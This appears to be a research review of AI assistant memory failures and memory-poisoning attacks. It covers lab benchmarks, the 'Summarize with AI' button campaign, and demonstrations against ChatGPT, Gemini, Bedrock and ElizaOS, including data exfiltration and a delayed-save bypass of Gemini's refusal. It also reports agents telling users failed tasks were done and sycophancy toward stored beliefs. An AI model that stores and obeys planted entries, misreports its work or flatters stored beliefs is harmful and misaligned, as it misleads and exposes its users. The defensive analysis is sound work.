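| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished better than it would have without memory, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek finished worse.

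Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the update process at a time to find out which part does the harm. GPT-5.4 scored 43% under ordinary updating. When it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, it scored 64%. When it could only add lessons, it scored 50% if it saw the earlier ones while writing and 70% if it didn't. So editing old lessons lowered the score by about 20 points, and so did seeing them while writing new ones. Keeping the raw records of past attempts, with no lessons, gave the best score, 77%.

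Rewritten lessons often lost the conditions under which they applied, much as Amara's entry lost her hometown. In a simulated online shop, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and deleting it raised the agent's success rate. These tests concern lessons about tasks, and a short fact such as a birthday has less detail that could be lost or distorted in this way.

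### Errors that confirm themselves

A false entry can also multiply when an assistant saves its own answers, as with the penicillin allergy, and each copy makes the next search more likely to find the error. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this loop in a controlled experiment in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They started with ten records about an invented company, nine of which had one wrong digit in a financial figure. At each of 150 steps, the system drew eight records at random, asked a model for the figure and saved the answer as a new record, without ever deleting old ones.

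Let f be the share of false records, n the number of records, and g(f) the probability that the model writes the false figure when the share is f. The average change in f at each step is then approximately

(g(f) − f) / n

The store gets worse if the model writes the false figure into new records more often than it already appears in existing ones. Suppose 60 of 100 records contain the false figure. If the model writes it into 70% of new records, the false share will rise, but if the model writes it into only half of them, the share will slowly fall.

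Averages hide how single runs ended, though. Of 220 runs with five fairly small models, 173 ended with mostly false stores, 39 with mostly true ones, and 8 in between. Four of the five models were diluting the error on average at the start, yet most of their runs still ended with mostly false stores. The outcome depended heavily on chance in the first few answers. In two runs, Gemma 3 27B began with eight records in front of it, seven of them false. In one run it gave the true figure, and the store ended 7% false. In the other it repeated the false figure, and the store ended 99% false.

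Models are less likely to repeat an error from a retrieved record when they have other knowledge to draw on. In a version of the test that used real facts, such as capital cities, all the retrieved records were sometimes false. When they were, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. An assistant has no general knowledge of whether a user's sister has an allergy, so the rate for personal facts is probably closer to 71%.

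True records also help more if they arrive early. When Chen and colleagues guaranteed 15 true answers out of the 150, the store ended mostly false in 20% of runs if those answers came first and 40% if they came last, compared with 47% with no guaranteed answers. A safeguard that saved an answer only if it agreed with most existing records did harm when most of those records were false, because it rejected corrections. Every model's store then ended about 99% false. Larger models were no safer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended all 20 of its runs with a mostly false store.

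No ordinary user asks the same question 150 times, and most products merge or overwrite entries. The outcome also depends on how records are retrieved. When only one record in ten was false at the start, ranking records by similarity instead of drawing them at random cut the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points.

An assistant can also pick up an error by agreeing with its user. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines agents that agree with a mistaken claim, save it and carry it into later chats. One agent answered related questions in a later chat wrongly 36.3% of the time. The rate fell only to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, but explicitly editing the memory lowered it to 30.3%. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that even deleting the entry may not be enough, because the agent may already have written other entries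 influenced by it.

### True entries in the wrong conversation

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two kinds of memory misuse by giving them a list of memories and a question. One is cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. The other is memory-induced sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's stored belief on a question that calls for an objective answer. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 98% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates, at 4% and 59%.

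These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as failed if even one of three answers was bad. Still, the memories contributed to the failures. When they swapped in memories from other cases, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its former rate. Sycophancy also fell substantially when they removed the memories.

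Both the retriever and the generator contribute to this. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark, reports that memory systems retrieve entries even when nothing in the store is relevant, and that models then give those entries too much weight. The models' answers also contain more deferential wording.

Stricter retrieval reduces the misuse but also removes much of the benefit. When Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues supplied only memories above a 60% similarity threshold, leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. Similarity doesn't reliably separate useful memories from harmful ones, because a belief that biases an answer is often about the same subject as the question.

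### When an entry is worse than none

Memory often improves answers. On the PersistBench questions that needed a memory, the median failure rate was only 16.5%. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 54% to 90% by giving it raw records of successful past attempts. The useful question is therefore how many entries can be wrong before a memory store does more harm than good.

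Stale entries are a good test because the same entry can be right one day and wrong the next. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on small calendar, task-list and mail services. After an agent completed one task, the service changed without warning. For example, the number for the highest priority changed from 1 to 4. The service still accepted requests in the old form without an error message.

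When the documentation didn't explain what such numbers meant, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks. Agents with up-to-date experience succeeded in all of them, and agents with outdated experience succeeded in 23%. In 92% of the failures in this setting, the agent told the user the task was done.

These three figures are enough to work out a break-even point. Let C be the success rate with a correct entry, N the rate with no entry and W the rate with a wrong one. If a share p of entries is wrong, the average success rate with memory is (1 − p)C + pW. This equals N when

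p = (C − N) / (C − W) = (100 − 63) / (100 − 23) ≈ 48%

In this setting, memory helps as long as fewer than about half of the entries are out of date. But that threshold depends heavily on how well the agent can do without memory. When Xu and colleagues supplied complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, and the threshold fell below a quarter.

The formula also treats all failures as equally bad, but a distorted entry can do more harm than a missing one. A missing entry may lead the assistant to ask the user, while a distorted one can lead it to state a falsehood confidently. Liu and Zhao found that on questions that depended on a particular memory, removing it caused slightly more failures than distorting it, but a count of failures doesn't measure their harm. Suppose that only memory can answer a question and that a false answer does ten times as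 much harm as no answer. The break-even error rate is then one in ten. A false answer may be about as bad as no answer for a restaurant suggestion, but it could be far more than ten times as bad for a drug allergy.

Averages like these can hide a single harmful entry in a useful store. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looks for such entries by comparing runs of the same task. If an agent succeeds three times without memory and then fails with it, a judge finds where the failed run diverged and which entry, if any, caused it. The harm depends on what else the assistant can consult. *MemDoctor* (2026) inserted errors into an agent's memory. Distorted entries raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else supported the right answer, and by 10 points when other records or images did.

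## How outsiders plant false memories

The false entries described so far arose by accident, but outsiders can also plant them on purpose, because an assistant forms memories from the emails, web pages and files it reads as well as from what its user types. Memory poisoning means causing an assistant to store a false or unauthorised entry that affects later conversations.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) describe an assistant that handles its user's inbox. It receives a message saying that a colleague has a new email address, and saves the address. When the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. The saved entry accurately records what the email said, but the claim is false, and the sender had no authority to change the user's contacts. Across five agents and four models, the agents saved about 98% of the planted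 messages to memory, and the messages took effect later in about 60% of tests. The attacker only needed to be able to email the user, and did not need access to the agent or its memory.

### How it differs from related attacks

Memory poisoning is easy to confuse with three other attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that the model is reading now | While that text is in the context window |
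| Poisoning a document collection | Documents that the assistant searches | When a search returns the planted document |
| Poisoning training data | The examples that shape the model's weights | In conversations with the trained model, often only when a trigger phrase appears |
| Memory poisoning | The assistant's own notes | When the system retrieves the entry in a later conversation |

In a prompt injection, an assistant wrongly treats text in something it reads as an instruction and obeys it. The effect normally ends with the session, so the attacker has to get the text in front of the model every time. Dash and colleagues point out that memory poisoning needs only one successful write. The two attacks overlap, because an attacker can inject an instruction to save something. But poisoning doesn't require an instruction, since an assistant may also save a new address that an email merely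 states.

In memory poisoning, the assistant usually rewrites the attacker's claim in its own words and stores it beside things the user really said. A document planted in a searchable collection, by contrast, is still the attacker's text in an identifiable file.

Poisoning training data changes the model itself. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with poisoning memory records, which the model only reads while it runs. A poisoned record therefore affects only the people who use the memory store that contains it.

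### Three conditions for harm

A false entry does harm only if three things happen. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues express them in the notation introduced earlier. With m as the false entry, U as the input that carries it and U′ as a later input, the conditions are:

1. The writer stores the entry: m ∈ W(U, M)
2. The retriever returns it later: m ∈ R(U′, M′)
3. The generator's answer y, or the agent's action, reflects it.

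*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same three conditions and adds that the stored entry can be a summary rather than the attacker's exact text, as long as it preserves the false claim.

The attacker acts only before the first step, by controlling a document that forms part of U. The document's wording can also make later retrieval and use more likely. In the later conversation, the user asks a question, the product's own retriever fetches the entry, and its generator uses it to answer. The attacker doesn't have to be present or know when the user will ask, because the entry stays in the store until a related question comes up. The original document may no longer exist by then.

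To see how the stages combine, suppose that an assistant stores the false entry in 50% of cases, retrieves a stored entry for 80% of related questions, and acts on a retrieved entry 50% of the time. The chance that one document and one later question lead to harm is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20

or 20%. Each rate has to count only the cases that passed the stage before it, or the multiplication doesn't work.

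The risk grows with each related question because the false entry stays in the store after the first answer. Once stored, the entry has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of making any related answer wrong. If the user asks ten such questions and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99%. The overall risk then rises from 20% to almost 50%, which is the write rate. If the assistant had stored the false entry in only 5% of cases, the overall risk could never exceed 5%, however many questions the user asked.

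### Measuring each stage

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the three stages separately and then together. They built 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document (such as a news article, a legal filing or a piece of code) and a false memory that an attacker might want stored. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. In the other 200, it was about what an agent should do, such as where to send files. The researchers hid the same text in every document, changing only the memory it was meant to plant.

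The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the system stored the false memory. "Model" means the model talking to the user also writes the memories, and "manager" means a separate memory manager writes them.

| Model | Preferences and beliefs: model | Preferences and beliefs: manager | Agent actions: model | Agent actions: manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
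| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

Every figure was lower when a separate manager saved the memories. In this test the manager received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so it could save the false claim only if the claim appeared in the reply. In a smaller test that paired six assistants with five managers, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored 24% of the false memories when it was the manager, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stored 64%.

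Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model, especially when the false memory concerned an action. When it saved nothing, it often told the user that the document contained a suspicious request, whereas the other models usually just answered the question. The rates also depended on the setup. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in an imitation of ChatGPT's setup and less in imitations of Claude's and Gemini's, which present documents and describe the memory tool differently.

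The rates also depend on the attack. With an older attack, GPT-5.4 stored only 3% of the false preferences, but DeepSeek still stored 79%. A low rate against one known attack is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a new one.

#### From storage to action

For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues tested 400 of the false memories in new conversations without the document. Half of these conversations were on a subject related to the false memory. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The ranges below cover all six assistants, and the last column counts only cases in which the false memory was in the context window.

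| Later conversation | False memory retrieved | Answer or action reflected it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat on a related subject | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Chat on an unrelated subject | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Related agent task | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Unrelated agent task | 13–18% | 6–17% |

The paper's most prominent figure, 60–89%, is described in the abstract as the share of retrieved memories that led to the action the attacker wanted, but in the introduction as the share of memories retrieved. The results table supports the abstract's description, since it puts retrieval at 94–98% in tasks related to the false memory. The abstract doesn't mention that the 60–89% figure covers only those tasks. Across related and unrelated tasks together, the range was 33–53%.

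Relevance matters because a false memory related to the user's question looks like useful background. If an entry falsely lists a health condition for the user, the model can adapt its advice to that condition and still appear to answer the question well. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models often treated invented personal details as firm requirements.

The retrieval method can weaken this protection. A similarity search that always returned a fixed number of entries retrieved the false memories about agent actions in 98–99% of unrelated tasks, even when that number was only five. For false preferences and beliefs, reducing the number of returned entries from 15 to five cut retrieval in unrelated chats from 34–44% to 3–6%.

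#### The whole sequence

The researchers then combined the stages for five of the assistants, counting every failed write as a failure of the attack. The full attack succeeded in 41% of related chats with GPT-5.4, 74% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between those rates with the other three. In related agent tasks, it succeeded 60–66% of the time with four of the models and 3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the later request was unrelated, it succeeded in at most 1% of chats and 5% of agent tasks.

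Models with similar overall rates can be weak at different stages. In related chats, GPT-5.4 stored 94% of the false memories but acted on fewer than half of those it retrieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 72% but acted on 83% of those it retrieved, so it had the higher overall rate, 52%. In agent tasks, Claude avoided harm almost entirely by refusing to store false memories. It stored 3 of 100, and the system retrieved and acted on all three.

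These rates come from laboratory tests. The researchers had to reconstruct some of the products' internal prompts, and they used a language model to judge whether each answer reflected the false memory. They also chose later requests to test the memories, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. Still, most of a sample of successful cases also worked on the live ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi websites.

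### Nine weaknesses and six kinds of attack

Dash and colleagues looked for the features of memory systems that make such writes possible and found nine.

Outsiders can plant false memories partly because the model can't firmly separate instructions from data or tell which source a passage came from. The rules about what to save are also often vague, and the software doesn't check what the model selects.

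The other five weaknesses are in the instructions for summarising a conversation and in the surrounding software. The instructions usually don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. The software mixes text from every source in one context window. It starts a summary when the window fills up, so outside material can affect the timing. It also turns finished tasks into reusable procedures without inspecting them. Some agents revise their own procedures and treat every run that finishes without an error as proof that the steps are sound, so a harmful step that causes no error can become more entrenched with each run. A better model would not remove most of these weaknesses.

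The researchers then tested six kinds of attack on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, using 3,240 cases in settings such as email, web browsing and file handling. "Stored" is the percentage of cases in which the false entry reached memory. "Took effect" is the percentage of stored entries that influenced a later session, which required the agent to both retrieve and use them.

| What the outside material does | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: took effect | HERMES: stored | HERMES: took effect |
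|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to save something | 18 | 44 | 43 | 86 |
| Makes the save depend on a reply the user is likely to give | 68 | 14 | 76 | 93 |
| Repeats a claim so that a summary treats it as important | 45 | 11 | 85 | 70 |
| States a plausible false fact | 8 | 6 | 65 | 42 |
| Presents a fake record of a past success | 32 | 12 | 73 | 35 |
| Adds a harmful step to a task that becomes a procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58 | 62 |
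| Average | 34 | 17 | 67 | 65 |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap must come from the systems around it. HERMES saves more readily and summarises its memory once it reaches only 2,200 characters. It also loads stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. These features help HERMES remember more, but they also help an attacker. Dash and colleagues tested no other model, and they supplied much of the outside material as text marked untrusted instead of having the agent fetch it. The percentages could therefore differ in a working product.

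#### Why filters miss plausible facts

Existing prompt injection filters, which scan incoming text for suspicious instructions, catch only some of these attacks. They work best on the first three in the table, which leave a visible pattern such as a command or heavy repetition, and less well on the other three, which leave no such pattern. The best of the four filters that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with a visible pattern but only 43% of those without one.

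One example is a network guide that presents a fake login page as the normal way to reconnect to the office Wi-Fi. Read by itself, the passage looks just like a real policy. It contains no command for a filter to find, and an agent may save it because it seems useful. To discover the problem, a system would have to use information from outside the text, either to compare the claim with the real policy or to check whether the guide's author has any right to set one.

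This also limits what we can conclude from Claude's good results in *Hidden in Memory*. In the refusals that Pulipaka and colleagues reproduce, Claude pointed to an instruction embedded in the document. It might be less resistant to a false statement without an instruction.

### What happens over many later tasks

Most of these experiments test a poisoned entry with a single later request, but agents may work for months with the same memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack. One set of sequences stayed within a single area, another mixed all four, and a third mixed them after filling the memory with earlier conversations. In most runs, the attacker's text appeared only once, in the first task.

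The researchers gave the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, five different memory systems. The table shows results for sequences that stayed within one area. The last column shows results when they repeated the test with text tuned to each memory system.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text (%) | Later tasks that retrieved it (%) | Later tasks that carried out the attacker's aim (%) | The same, with tuned text (%) |
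|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 21 | 44 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 8 | 9 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 15 | 46 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 8 | 21 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 20 | 30 |

Four of the systems stored at least part of the planted text almost every time, so most of the difference between them arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, saves full records of events, but its searches return short statements about how people and things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the planted text exactly, yet its search results did not include it. Mem0 stored the text less often, possibly because it extracts separate facts from a session and discards much of the rest.

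Tuning the text increased harm on all five systems, though not always by making retrieval much more frequent. With Letta, the share of later tasks that triggered retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of those retrievals that led to the attacker's aim rose from 24% to 64%. An average for untuned text can therefore understate the harm a determined attacker could do.

The false entry could also lead to new ones, because when an agent retrieved it and acted on it, the memory system could save a record of that action. With A-MEM, about 40% of the later tasks that retrieved poisoned material retrieved at least one of these newer entries, even with untuned text. This resembles the accidental loop in which an assistant saves its own mistaken answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries together can make an instruction look like an established practice.

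In sequences that mixed all four areas, the share of tasks in which the assistant carried out the attacker's aim fell in most systems as more sessions passed. Letta was the exception and stayed at about 15% even after more than 30 sessions, probably because it supplies a core block of memory to every session. In four of the five systems, the false entry sometimes affected tasks outside its own area, though less often than tasks within it. For example, an entry about banking could affect an office task.

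### The case for lower risk

Much of the evidence for a lower risk concerns MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues introduced in 2025. It targets agents that keep one memory for all their users and learn by imitating their own past answers, which they save without checking for errors. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions that lead the agent to store misleading records. In the medical version, a question about one patient then produces another patient's data. Across three kinds of agent, 98.2% of attempts to store such a record succeeded, and 76.8% of later questions about the target got wrong answers.

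In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) suspected that these tests overstated the attack's success because the memories held so few genuine records. They repeated the medical attack, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine records, two of which concerned the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 7% with GPT-4o mini and from 53% to zero with Llama 3.1 8B.

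The paper attributes the two results to different causes. With GPT-4o mini, genuine records about the patient matched the later question better than the false ones and pushed them out of the search results. With Llama, the false records were still accepted almost every time, but the model followed the genuine examples instead. Retrieving ten records instead of three weakened both effects, and the attack's success rate rose to 38% with GPT-4o mini and 27% with Llama.

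Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder still in a hospital system with millions of records, but they tested only one pair of patients, which is too few to establish that. The total number of records probably matters less than how many concern the same subject. In Dong and colleagues' tests, as the number of unrelated questions from ordinary users rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one medical dataset but stayed above 80% on another and above 95% in a shopping task.

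A personal assistant's memory may hold only one entry on a subject, or none. If no other entry mentions a colleague's email address, a false address will be the only one the assistant can retrieve from memory.

Newer results help show where genuine memories offer protection. Pulipaka and colleagues found that genuine memories made little difference to whether most models stored a false entry. With GPT-5.4, for instance, the average write rate across several attacks and defences was 39% without existing memories and 40% with them. Yang and colleagues compared task sequences that began with about 48 ordinary conversations in memory with similar sequences that began with an empty memory. They also found little difference at the writing stage, but a large difference afterwards.

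Four of the five systems still stored the planted text in more than 95% of runs. But every system retrieved it less often, with the sharpest drop in Letta, from 56% of later tasks to 8%. The systems then carried out the attacker's aim in at most 5% of later tasks, and Letta did so in none. With Memora, where the rate was 5%, the entry still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs, because each run gave it many chances to take effect.

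So the risk from any one planted document is lower than the headline figures suggest, particularly for someone whose assistant already stores many memories and who never returns to the subject. None of these studies measured how often assistants read such documents in everyday use, and without that figure nobody can calculate the risk to an average user. A low success rate may still be worthwhile for an attacker. If 100,000 assistants read the same web page and the attack succeeds on 1% of them, it affects 1,000 people, and the attacker had to write only one page.

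## Memory attacks on deployed products, and why they are hard to trace

Success rates from a laboratory don't show whether anyone uses memory poisoning against real people. The evidence about real products comes in three grades.

| Grade | What it establishes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A researcher can plant a false entry in real software, usually in an account or agent of their own | ChatGPT (2024 and later), Gemini (2025), Amazon Bedrock Agents (2025), ElizaOS (2025) |
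| Attempt in the wild | Somebody is trying to plant entries in strangers' assistants | "Summarize with AI" buttons (2026) |
| Documented loss | An identified person or organisation lost money, data or something else of value, and investigators traced the loss to a false entry | None of these cases |

A demonstration proves that an attack can work, but not that anyone uses it, and even a real attempt may have failed.

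### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that some of these requests also told the assistant to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source, or to favour it in future conversations. A visitor could discover this only by inspecting the link or reading the request in the assistant.

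The researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole passages of marketing copy in the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that add such buttons to a website, which their makers promote as a way to get more citations from AI.

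These requests are hard to filter because they arrive as the user's own message. One of Copilot's protections separates the user's instructions from outside content, but here a company wrote the words and the user submitted them with a click. An entry such as "this company is a trusted source" then looks like the user's preference, even though the user never expressed it.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or how many users later got a different answer. It writes that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour in Copilot that people had reported earlier. Its most alarming example, in which a finance chief commits millions to a supplier on a poisoned recommendation, is hypothetical. The count of 50 prompts also does not show how common the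 practice is, because thousands of buttons can use the same prompt and the researchers looked only at links in email.

Later accounts have overstated Microsoft's finding. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, refers to over 50 companies, apparently giving the number of prompts as the number of companies. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), who study poisoning in shared memory stores, write that the 31 companies were "actively poisoning AI assistant memory", but Microsoft showed only that the companies were trying to.

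#### From attempts to effects

A much larger survey of a related practice shows that attempts to manipulate AI systems can far outnumber successes. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. They found about 12,000 on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million, and another 3,300 through two other search services. About 1,500 of these instructions were meant to manipulate someone's reputation. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time. The 8% rate came from smaller models reading plain text, and it fell to about 1% or less when the text kept the page's structure.

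Those instructions concerned the page a model was reading, not its memory. The search also relied on known attack phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so it would probably miss a polite request to remember a company. And a model has more reason to ignore a command in a web page than one in the user's own message. The low rates therefore don't apply directly to Microsoft's buttons.

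For a button to bias an answer, the assistant must store the entry, retrieve it and use it. Experiments in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026), published in October, provide evidence on the last step. Hagar asked six current OpenAI and Anthropic models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Each model had a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. In some trials, the model also received a one-line memory saying that the user liked to read a particular publisher.

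That line raised the share of answers that cited the publisher among their first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. For GPT-6 Luna, for example, the share rose from 8% to 58% with a right-leaning publisher. The Claude models already cited most of the ten articles, so the memory mainly moved the publisher up their lists. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect, which suggests that the memory's content mattered, not just its presence.

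Another memory described the user as distrusting mainstream media and developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy claim in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited these articles.

Hagar inserted the memories directly, so these figures apply only after an entry is in place. If one click in ten led to a stored entry, and a company's entry had the same effect as a reader's preference, the average change among people who clicked would be only three or four points. Microsoft's report doesn't give the real storage rate. It is also reasonable for an assistant to cite a publisher that the user likes. The buttons are a problem because the preference they store is the company's.

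### Demonstrations on real products

In May 2024, a month after ChatGPT gained memory, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that text on a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June, Rehberger submitted a more serious version, in which the saved entry was an instruction. In every later conversation, the instruction made ChatGPT's Mac app send the user's messages and its own replies to a server that an attacker could control.

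OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024. But according to Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published on Embrace The Red, the fix only blocked the route by which the data left. A web page or document could still make ChatGPT save a memory.

The security company Radware later achieved a similar result with a shared file. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how ChatGPT stored instructions from the file and then carried out the attacker's task before answering each new question. In the demonstration, the task was to leak data. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reports that Radware bypassed ChatGPT's protections to leak it.

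Gemini was harder to attack because it generally refused to use its memory tool while processing untrusted text. Rehberger avoided this protection by delaying the save. A document caused Gemini to add a condition to the conversation. When the user next gave an ordinary reply, Gemini treated it as permission and recorded that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* reports that Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the memory.

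Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack on Gemini's memory as low. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, it argued that an attacker would have to trick someone into summarising a malicious document, and that Gemini's memory had limited effect on a session. The first point is open to doubt, since people often ask assistants to summarise documents by strangers. The second describes an early version of the feature, which saved facts about the user. Gemini can now also infer personal details from past chats.

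#### Amazon Bedrock and cryptocurrency agents

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel chatbot with memory and then attacked it. The chatbot ran on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to build their own assistants. In the scenario, an attacker persuades a user to give the chatbot a link to a page about national parks that contains hidden text. The chatbot answers normally, but when the session ends, Bedrock has a model summarise the conversation for storage, and the hidden text causes that model to include the attacker's instructions in the summary. Bedrock adds the summary to the agent's standing instructions in later sessions, and the chatbot then silently sends the user's conversation history to the attacker.

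Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) describes this as an unsolved problem with language models, not a flaw in Bedrock. Unit 42 had left off Guardrails, Amazon's optional screening feature, and Amazon replied that turning on its protection against prompt attacks would be effective. That may well be true of this attack, which used hidden commands, but in tests by Dash and colleagues, prompt injection filters worked much less well against plausible false facts.

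Researchers at Princeton University showed that one user's false memory entry can harm another user. They studied ElizaOS, free software for building agents that can hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In their attack, one user sends the agent a message that looks like a system rule and directs all transfers to the attacker's address. The agent saves the message to a memory shared by all its users. When a different user later asks for an ordinary transfer, the agent sends the money to the attacker.

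The Princeton team then built a benchmark with over 150 tasks and more than 500 attack cases. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, the university's own account by d'Oleire Uquillas, reports that even the strongest of the four models followed poisoned memories more than half the time. Asking the user to confirm each transfer helped little, because the agent filled in the attacker's address before asking. Additional security training for the model worked best, cutting the attack's success rate to about 2% on simpler tasks. d'Oleire Uquillas also reports that agents built with ElizaOS have over $25 million under their control.

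#### Reports from the second half of 2026

More recent reports add demonstrations and warnings, but no documented loss. *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report from July, describes MEMGHOST, an attack that plants false memories through a single email. Even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved the false data in 49% of cases. *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory* (Pal, 2026), published the same month, covers GhostWriter, another attack developed by researchers, which plants false memories in agents to influence their later answers and actions.

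In August, the security company Forcepoint published a threat model describing how an attack could proceed. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* summarises the central scenario, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later during an unrelated task. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, on Forcepoint's own site, calls this an emerging class of attack.

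### Why the cause is hard to find

In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia warns that a false entry may take effect weeks after an attacker plants it. On Bedrock, developers can keep memories for up to 365 days, so the gap could be almost a year.

Suppose an employee clicks a poisoned summary button in August, and the company's assistant recommends the wrong supplier in October. An investigator who reads the October conversation finds a normal question and a confident answer, with no suspicious text. The August conversation may look normal too. It did in Unit 42's demonstration, because the hidden text affected only the summary that the system wrote afterwards.

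To establish the cause, the investigator must find out which entries were in the context window in October, which session produced each one, and what outside material the assistant read in that session. Then they must check whether removing an entry changes the answer. These records may not exist, because an entry can outlast the chat that produced it and audit logs may omit memory actions. An entry that the system has merged with others may have no single source.

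The lack of documented losses is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred. But it isn't evidence of hidden losses either, because there would also be no documented losses if the attacks had failed.

### The Misattribution Gap experiment

An investigator who can't see the false entry may blame the model instead. Ahad and colleagues call this the Misattribution Gap. They illustrate it with an invented company whose board reports keep exposing customer numbers. The company retrains its model, but the problem returns because retraining doesn't remove the cause, a false policy document in a shared memory store.

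The researchers tested the idea on a chain of three agents. The first looked up company policies, the second summarised what they required, and the third wrote a report for executives. All three shared a store of 90 ordinary documents. The researchers added a single document that looked like a compliance policy but led the agents to include information the rules prohibited, such as customer or patient numbers. They repeated this with 70 different documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records.

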